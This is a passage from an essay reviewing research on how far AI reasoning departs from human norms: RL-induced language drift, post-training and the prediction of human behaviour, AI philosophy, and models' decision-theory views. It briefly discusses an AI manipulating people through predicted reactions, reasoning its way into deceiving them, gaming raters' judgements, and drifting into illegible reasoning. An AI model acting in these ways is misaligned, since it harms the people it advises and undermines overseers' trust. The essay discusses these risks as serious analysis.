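Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to the grandmasters. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
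| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, though it looks like a waste of time, weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess teachers usually warn against, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster, commenting on another puzzle for this concept, called a key idea "not natural"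 but could explain what AlphaZero's move achieved.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves, though players at this level do so anyway. Because the researchers had already selected concepts that another network could learn, the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

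Even so, this is good evidence that a system trained without human games can have ideas that people find unnatural but can partly learn. Schut and colleagues suspect that people approach a position with expectations about which ideas are relevant, while AlphaZero formed its own. If so, AlphaZero differs from the grandmasters partly in these expectations, and examples can change what the grandmasters expect.

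### Rewarding a language model for right answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks applies something like AlphaZero's training to a network that has already learned from human text. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

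If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without checking which words helped. A pointless remark in a successful attempt gets the same advantage as the decisive step, although over many problems the useful steps should appear in successful attempts more often.

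If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore has to start from methods the model already uses at least occasionally, and at first these come mostly from pretraining.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used this algorithm to train R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They skipped the usual human demonstrations because they suspected that human reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They based the reward on the final answer and on whether the model used a simple format to separate that answer from its working. R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's.

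As training went on, R1-Zero wrote out longer reasoning, checked its steps and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. The word must have come from human text, since a learner that had never read any would have no reason to use it. But checking one's work helps to get right answers, so training would reward it in almost any learner. R1-Zero probably learned this way of expressing doubt from human text, then used it more because it helped produce right answers.

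R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning written in a more conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators had corrected, and later training added a reward for keeping to one language.

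An early version of R1, trained on these examples, scored 59.0% on the American competition. Guo and colleagues attribute its shortfall against R1-Zero to the small number of examples. After further training, R1 scored 79.8%, slightly more than R1-Zero, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1 therefore kept most of the gains while producing readable working, though DeepSeek changed too many things between the two models to show how readability itself affected the scores.

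### Does written reasoning stay in ordinary language?

Bilingual people often switch languages in mid-sentence, so R1-Zero's mixing of languages is weak evidence that its reasoning is unhuman. However, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many of the most advanced models use constructions that English grammar allows but that people rarely use and find hard to follow. It suggests that human language has to suit readers who have limited memory and take in one word at a time, and that training on coding and mathematics does not impose the same requirement.

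*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example of odd wording in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This states an ordinary rule, that only owners can merge. More extreme cases are harder to interpret. An evaluation of GPT-5 found private reasoning that broke into fragments such as "Ear illusions", and Sullivan and Koller cite research in which removing illegible passages considerably reduced models' accuracy. Those passages apparently did something useful, but a human reader might still have accepted the reasoning if it had been translated.

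Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only final answers sets no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language, because any wording that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does set a limit, because wording unlike those texts makes its predictions worse. These results concern how much drift each kind of training allows, and a model may have no reason to drift even when its training allows it.

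They trained versions of three small models on school mathematics problems, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. Other models then read part of the working, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-trained versions wrote working that was harder to follow than the imitation-trained versions did, scoring −0.24 and −0.17 on a summary measure where 0 means equally easy. Qwen showed almost no difference, at 0.02.

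Unlike Llama and Gemma, Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Before training, about 61% of its responses contained the right answer in some form, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Much of what Qwen learned was to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it has to discover a new way of solving problems, and changes little when the reward only brings out an ability it already has. This is plausible but far from established, because they tested only three small models on one set of problems.

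Separately trained copies of Llama also had more trouble following one another's working after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and so did copies of Gemma. The copies seem to have picked up different quirks, which had less to do with what the task required. If rewards had pushed them all towards one better language for mathematics, they should have understood each other well.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits how much reward a model can earn. This sounds as though good reasoning must eventually become unreadable, but the result depends on how they measure drift. For each question, they compare the probability P(*r*) that a person would write a response *r* with the model's probability M(*r*):

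drift = Σ P(*r*) × ln(P(*r*) ÷ M(*r*)), adding over every possible response

A model can drift from human language by this measure just by making fewer mistakes. If people get a problem right 80% of the time, a model that words every response exactly as they do but is right 90% of the time has a drift of 0.04. The drift rises to 0.43 at 99% and 0.88 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. The theorem therefore doesn't separate strange working from the loss of human errors. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, right answers would require either new working or old words with new meanings. This reply is more persuasive for those problems than for ones people usually get right.

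Training for reasoning can also produce ordinary language. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that came to use words such as "premise", "reasoning" and "mentioned" more often in its working, without any instruction about vocabulary. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, differed much more in how much reasoning they wrote than in the length of each step.

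### Do models predict people better or worse after post-training?

Another way to measure a model's distance from people is to test how well it predicts their choices. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to what the participant did next, using the same kind of formula as the pretraining loss.

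Post-trained models almost always predicted people less well than the base models they came from. The average effect size was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The largest losses were in experiments on reasoning and on language.

Binz and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The base models became better at predicting people, but post-training reduced this ability more with each generation.

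| Generation | Average loss from instruction training (effect size) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Greater ability did not by itself make models worse at predicting people. Base models that learn more from human text should predict human choices better, and they did. New assistants did not necessarily predict people less well than earlier ones, because their better base models may have made up for some or all of the larger loss from further training.

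The measure can penalise a model for predicting the correct answer when a participant gets it wrong. In one experiment, participants judged whether compound words exist in English, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A model that expected people to recognise the word would score worse. Post-trained models might also do badly merely because they are too confident, but Binz and colleagues found that the models' top choices matched people's less often than before post-training, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

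Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, come closer to showing what replaces the human pattern. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted people's decisions in games and lotteries. The table shows how often the base model predicted better and how often the post-trained model did, excluding pairs that gave unusable predictions.

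| What people were doing | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding repeatedly whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Playing a simple game ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Playing a simple game once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models did better when people had a history with their opponent, which gives people reasons to retaliate, return a favour or stop believing a seller. Post-trained models did better on single decisions, where people stay closer to textbook answers. The advantage also switched within games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32, but from the second round on they won 4 and lost 82.

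In the games that people played once, Shapira and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with the textbook standard, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions, while the correlation for people's actual choices was 0.62. Post-training moved the models towards the equilibrium and, in this case, also towards people.

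Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help the post-trained ones, and base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Post-training had therefore affected how well the models predicted people under these instructions, as well as how they would act themselves. Shapira and colleagues could test only models with openly available weights, so the strongest commercial systems may behave differently.

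A model's predictions of behaviour can change without the model losing human norms. People often fail to follow standards they endorse, so a model that predicts too much fairness or too few mistakes may have moved closer to those standards. The shift towards textbook answers looks more like losing human errors than developing non-human habits. This explanation is weaker for the bargaining results, because turning down an offer from a partner who has cheated you before isn't a mistake.

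### Training a model to be more like people

Post-training can also move a model closer to people, if developers train it to do so. Centaur (2025) is a language model trained further on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than it had before this training, with an average effect size of 0.28. This gain is larger than the average losses from ordinary post-training. Whether a model moves towards or away from people therefore seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on whether there is further training.

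Centaur's critics deny that accurate predictions make it a model of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could give the same outputs, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. It adds that today's neural networks differ fundamentally from brains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought, and the same method could in principle fit any kind of behavioural data, including non-human data.

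The critics are right that good predictions do not reveal the process behind them, and the process becomes important in unfamiliar situations. Centaur's success with new experiments is somewhat reassuring, but these were still psychology experiments, and Centaur can predict human mistakes without making them itself.

### What holds models near human norms, and what pulls them away

Human language gives a model's reasoning a human starting point, and rewards can build on it without replacing it, as Qwen's readable working shows. But the language constrains reasoning only weakly when training rewards nothing but the final answer. Developers can strengthen this constraint with examples or a reward for readability, as DeepSeek did, but these methods act on the wording. A model could still write clear English while relying on a premise that no reader would accept.

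Training on human ratings may move a model away from human norms, because it rewards what raters approve of, which can differ from what they would do themselves. For example, a rater may prefer a response that recommends a calm compromise with a neighbour, but refuse to speak to their own neighbour after an argument. The results from Shapira and colleagues fit this explanation, but their post-trained models had usually learned from demonstrations as well as ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

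Some developers also train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A principle like "admit when the evidence is weak" could make a model follow a human standard more consistently than people do. None of the studies above tested this.

Outcome-only rewards have been studied more directly than the other influences that could move models away from human norms. Sullivan and Koller changed the training method while keeping the starting model and the problems the same, so their experiment isolates its effect on wording better than most. It does not measure whether the models came to accept different inferences. Binz and colleagues' figure for reasoning models covers choices as well as wording, but it combines the effects of rewards with those of the rest of post-training.

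The effect of AI-written training data is harder to estimate. A model trained to imitate another model's text will tend to copy that model's habits, good and bad. DeepSeek used R1's output to train several smaller models, which gained much of R1's reasoning ability. To find out whether strange habits of inference spread in the same way, researchers could train one copy of a base model on human-written solutions and another on AI-written solutions to the same problems, then test which arguments each copy accepts.

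## Would an AI be moved by our arguments where nothing can check the answer?

A chess program that adopts a bad idea loses games, and a language model that adopts a bad rule of algebra gets wrong answers, but someone with a mistaken theory of promises may never find out. No experiment shows whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend who has died, and a proof checker like Lean could confirm only that a verdict follows from the premises it was given. Different kinds of mind are therefore under much less pressure to reach the same conclusions in philosophy and ethics. How an AI responds to an argument in these fields depends more on what it inherited from human writing and human raters, and on other habits it acquired in training.

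Developers have trouble with such subjects for the same reason. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) notes that training depends on plenty of data and reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or mathematics.

### Extending a concept to an unfamiliar case

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argued that advanced AI will have to do philosophy whether or not anyone asks it philosophical questions. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, mainly has in mind working out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case.

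Philosophers do this by going back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief. A man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so believes the right time. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say he knows the time. The philosopher can revise the definition or decide that the hesitation is a mistake. The aim is a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and judgements fit together as well as possible.

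An AI faces the same problem if it has learned what "honest" means from ordinary examples and then has to make a decision unlike any of them. Carlsmith expects this to happen often, because advanced systems will have information and abilities that people never had and will act in a world that AI has changed.

There may be no single correct way to extend a concept. In Carlsmith's example, two people could start from the same moral practices, extend them carefully and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal that an AI extends concepts the way they would, even though they can't say exactly what that way is. For this reason Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct. If there is no correct method, then teaching an AI to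 do philosophy is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

Carlsmith also explains why ethics might be harder than other subjects that lack quick feedback. We can't yet check a forecast for 2040, but we can grade the same forecaster on questions about last year. In ethics we can observe which views people come to agree on, but we can't tell from that whether those views are right.

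### Knowing how people reason and reasoning that way

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do philosophy that people would endorse, and the disposition if it reasons that way when it makes decisions.

He expects the capability to arrive eventually. An AI that is better than people at every intellectual task would be better at this one too, and would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case. But the capability might arrive only after people have started to rely on AI for work that needs it.

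He worries more about disposition. An anthropologist can learn to predict how a village court will rule without feeling bound by the court's reasoning. An AI could likewise predict which argument a thoughtful person would find decisive, yet give that argument no weight in its own plans.

Carlsmith's earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives some grounds for hope. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty before later training shapes its aims. Carlsmith thinks having the concept of honesty so early makes the model's motives more likely to come to involve it, though knowing what honesty means does not make a model honest. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. The argument is reasonable, though not a strong one, and Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that the motives of current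 systems would look strange if we really understood them.

An AI's concepts do not have to match ours perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may both behave honestly in every situation they ever face. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has "schmonesty" in place of honesty and extends it by "schmilosophy" in place of philosophy, and he thinks this AI too might be honest wherever honesty counts. Many philosophical mistakes also do little harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. A close match matters when the case is unusual and the stakes are high, and his main example is manipulation.

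### The adviser who can predict every reply

Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to sell her late mother's house. The AI knows her well enough to predict that she will sell if it begins with the repair bills and keep the house if it begins with her childhood there. Both answers contain the same true statements, and the AI has to put one of them first.

Our idea of manipulation comes from dealing with other people, who have a limited ability to predict our reactions. We have firm views about brainwashing but much less firm ones about emotional rhetoric. Carlsmith thinks advanced AIs will be better at predicting and controlling people's responses than parents are with children or advertisers with customers, so even a system that wants to avoid manipulating anyone will constantly face cases that our practices don't cover.

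Asking the woman which approach she prefers may not help. If the AI can predict that one wording will lead her to ask for the bills first and another will lead her to ask for the memories first, choosing the wording raises the same problem. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to follow.

The example also shows that an AI may be able to predict her objections without being disposed to respect them. It might know exactly which opening she would object to if she understood everything, and still use it.

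Carlsmith would postpone many hard philosophical questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until trustworthy AIs can help with them. He doubts that the question of manipulation can wait, because the researchers trying to make AI more trustworthy will be taking advice from systems able to manipulate them. He also thinks that AI systematically manipulating humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

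He proposes training systems on excellent examples of human philosophy, especially examples of people applying a principle to a real, unfamiliar decision, and having experts judge the systems' reasoning. Where the reasoning goes beyond what experts can judge, other AIs would help them, an approach called scalable oversight. He would also let systems reflect on their own principles in a safely contained setting and study the conclusions they reach.

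### Whose reflection?

The fullest reply to Carlsmith's essay came from Wei Dai, who has written for years about whether AI can do philosophy. Dai doubts that slow and expensive human feedback can solve the problem when there is no trustworthy standard behind it. He fears that AI could surpass people at nearly everything else while its philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, and that by then it might be too late to stop. Dai later saw one slim chance of avoiding this, if the AIs recognised that they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications, but he thinks they will probably lack this insight too.

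Dai also argues that human judgements are unsafe targets for a superhuman system to optimise. If philosophers reward arguments that seem profound to them, a strong enough system may learn to produce that impression by whatever means work best. A checker can catch a persuasive but wrong proof in mathematics, but in ethics there may be nothing to rely on except the philosophers' impression. Dai has so far found scalable oversight underwhelming.

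Dai also objects to the word "human", because people disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. A developer apparently has to choose between imposing one tradition on everybody and somehow reproducing the whole range, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had anticipated this problem and compared it to the question of whose wishes an aligned AI should follow. He deliberately takes no position on either question. That is consistent, but it means that "what humans would endorse on reflection" may not pick out one answer, even if an AI sincerely tries to find it.

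Other readers questioned the method. One warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject it and look for moral foundations that don't depend on fitting our intuitions. A reader of Carlsmith's newsletter worried that human examples would keep AI stuck in philosophy's current gridlock, and hoped that AI might go beyond us as AlphaGo did. But AlphaGo could improve on its human examples because every game had a winner. If an AI produced an equally surprising argument about the moral status of pigs, no such result would show whether it was right.

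### Do good rules of reasoning carry over?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, partly because AIs trained on human data should pick up many human intuitions. An AI that has never felt pain might be unable to see what is bad about it, but Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad.

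Agreement of that kind is good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of disposition, because a model can report the human verdict without giving it any weight. Pointless pain is also an easy case because people hardly disagree about it, so a model doesn't have to choose between traditions.

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that evolution selected for general intelligence, not philosophical insight, yet some insight followed. Superintelligence may bring philosophical insight too. But the essay concedes that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent. If the system had bad starting points, its beliefs could still be wrong.

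The most detailed proposal in the essay comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might put more weight on simple theories. The developers would compare the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the most successful ones and trust their answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman described a similar hope of extending advanced knowledge to subjects people now treat as subjective, including history and philosophy.

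The plan assumes that rules which succeed on checkable questions will also succeed on uncheckable ones. This seems right for some rules. A system that ignores counterexamples or is wildly overconfident will forecast badly, and those faults would also damage its ethical reasoning.

A preference for simplicity is more doubtful. Suppose a system that favours simple theories gets 91% of the checkable questions right, and one that trusts intuitions about cases gets 88%. The first system may be ahead because a few short laws describe a great deal of physics. If asked what makes a life go well, it might answer "pleasure and nothing else" because no rival theory is shorter. The other system might object that a lifetime spent attached to a pleasure machine seems to leave something out. A three-point lead on checkable questions is little reason to dismiss that objection. And if two systems differed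 only in their moral intuitions, they would get the same score on physics and forecasting, so the scores could not show which system's intuitions were better.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right rules may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions, and that morality may require the right starting intuitions, but sees no better way to gain assurance. A reader of the Forethought essay answered that we could still try to adjust for the differences. The reply was that developers should probably add philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. The reader thought this an improvement, but also wanted to examine whether the rules themselves seem plausible for philosophy. Both additions are sensible, but they reintroduce the reliance on human judgement that worries Dai. Another reader thought the contrast between the two kinds of question was overdrawn, since physics gives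 us good reason to believe that a star still exists after it has passed beyond the edge of the visible universe, where nobody can observe it. That is true, but physics has a well-tested theory that covers the star, and nothing comparable connects observations to what we ought to do.

There is a little direct evidence on whether skill carries over. The index that Cooper and colleagues built combines three tests:

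- how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments about philosophy, AI risk and similar subjects match experts' ratings (60% of the score);
- whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, so that it never thinks "A and B" likelier than A alone (20%);
- whether it can answer questions about decision theory that have a right answer (20%).

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024 as models became more capable in general, so some of the skill seems to carry over. It carries over imperfectly, though, since Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's models on many other tests but not on this index.

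The ratings test mostly measures agreement with one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. Where several experts rated the same argument, they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. A model could lose points by judging badly or by having defensible standards that these experts don't share.

### One box or two?

Newcomb's problem is a good test of what models accept where experts disagree. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, which seems a good reason to do the same. But the $1 million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000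 more than taking only the closed one.

Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for, and recommends taking one. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares devised, also recommends taking one, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the choice.

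Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a collection of questions about such problems in 2024, and found that stronger models were more likely to take one box. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the first group, and Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%. The best models can therefore identify what follows from each theory, but which theory they adopt remains an open question.

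*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test of seven leading models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. Professional philosophers are divided. In a 2020 survey, about 39% chose to take both boxes, which was the most common answer. Surveys of the wider public tend to split almost evenly.

The experimenter then asked whether the models would change their answer if the closed box could contain only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and worked out the average winnings:

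one box: 0.99 × $1,001 + 0.01 × $0 = $990.99

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Grok did the same calculation but still took one box. The post treats Grok's answer as the more principled because it didn't change with the stakes. DeepSeek's answer seems more principled to me, since at these stakes evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek followed the reasoning behind one-boxing, while Grok kept the conclusion when that reasoning no longer supported it. But each model answered only a few times, and some answers came from accounts that may have stored the user's preferences.

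The models may agree because they absorbed arguments for functional decision theory, which is popular on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. They may also agree because raters prefer answers that sound cooperative, or because one-boxing is right and capable reasoners converge on it. A reader of the post suggested that language models know how predictable they are and so have more reason than people do to take the predictor seriously. If so, a model and a person might apply the same norm and still choose differently.

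### Training that changes a philosophical opinion

A more careful experiment shows how easily training can change such views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on games against copies of itself. Each copy gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating, because the copy will probably do the same, while causal reasoning favours defecting.

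The researchers scored each attempt against the other attempts in a group of 16. If eight cooperate, each of them meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, for an average of (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) ÷ 15 = −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, for an average of (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07. The training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection. If it continues until all 16 defect, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

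After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and only two moved the other way. The effect also depended on the wording of the question:

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrational to cooperate with a copy of yourself | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
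| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Prefers causal decision theory, after learning that LessWrong users favour one box | 11.8% | 25.4% |

The training did not give the model one settled opinion. Most LessWrong users favor cooperating, so the trained model's answers to the first two questions contradicted each other. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi tended to reason its way to the view most users there hold.

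The result also bears on Shulman's proposal, because training with a numerical score did carry over to an abstract philosophical question. But the score favoured defection because of how the researchers paired the attempts, and that is no evidence that causal decision theory is true. The researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial systems. Other training may well have the opposite effect. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

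### Models agree where philosophers don't

The pattern extends beyond decision theory. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models the 2020 survey of professional philosophers. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. They tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism, and their answers resembled the clusters of views common among "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

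Only fairly small groups hold those views, so the resemblance is hard to explain as a copy of average human opinion. It is some evidence that the answers come from particular writers or from developers' choices in post-training. Freeborn warns against calling the answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its position under pressure.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed on only around half of 119 positions, including the view that human nature is both rational and irrational. Nobody has collected human answers to the same questions, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed more or less.

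Models also understate disagreement among the people they are asked to simulate. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked how each person would answer a set of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the philosophers' answers had an average variance of 0.062 per question, compared with between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models' answers. The models tended to assume that specialists in a field share its stereotypical views.

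Further training did not solve this. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' real answers, and it became better at reproducing which views go together. But the variance in its imaginary philosophers' answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, so they disagreed even less than before. The comparison is imperfect because the real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, mostly in areas they knew. Still, the result makes one of Dai's two options look harder, since a system meant to represent the whole range of human philosophy may narrow it without anyone noticing.

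### From a moral conclusion to an action

Surveys record which conclusions a model states, but not whether an argument could lead it to a new one. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that most tests of moral reasoning compare a model's values with people's, and far fewer check whether it can apply a moral principle. They built a small test of this skill and gave it to twelve leading models. Each model had to identify what matters in a situation and reason from premises to a verdict.

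Even a perfect score would show only that a model can follow a moral argument. A student can make a flawless case for vegetarianism in an exam and then eat a burger, either because they think the argument fails or because they accept it but don't act on it. A model could likewise write a perfect essay and reject the argument, or accept it without acting on it. Yudkowsky's old target, a morality that every AI must accept, would require ruling out both possibilities.

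Researchers could test copies of an AI agent that orders food for a company's meetings. They could give some copies a strong argument against factory farming and others an equally long text about office furniture, then compare their orders a week later, when nothing mentions animals and the vegetarian menu costs slightly more. If the first group praised the argument but ordered the same food as the second, the argument would have changed only what the agents said. If the first group ordered different food, the researchers would still need to check that those agents hadn't taken the argument as an instruction. In the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, stated beliefs and actions changed at different rates, which is a reason to measure both.

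We may not want an AI to act on every moral argument it accepts. Carlsmith mentions that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that other values outweigh honesty, and begin to deceive people. Many people who met a clever argument for deceiving everyone around them would suspect a mistake in it, even if they couldn't find one. That suspicion is an inferential norm, and an AI that learned our arguments without it could be persuaded by some that wouldn't persuade us.
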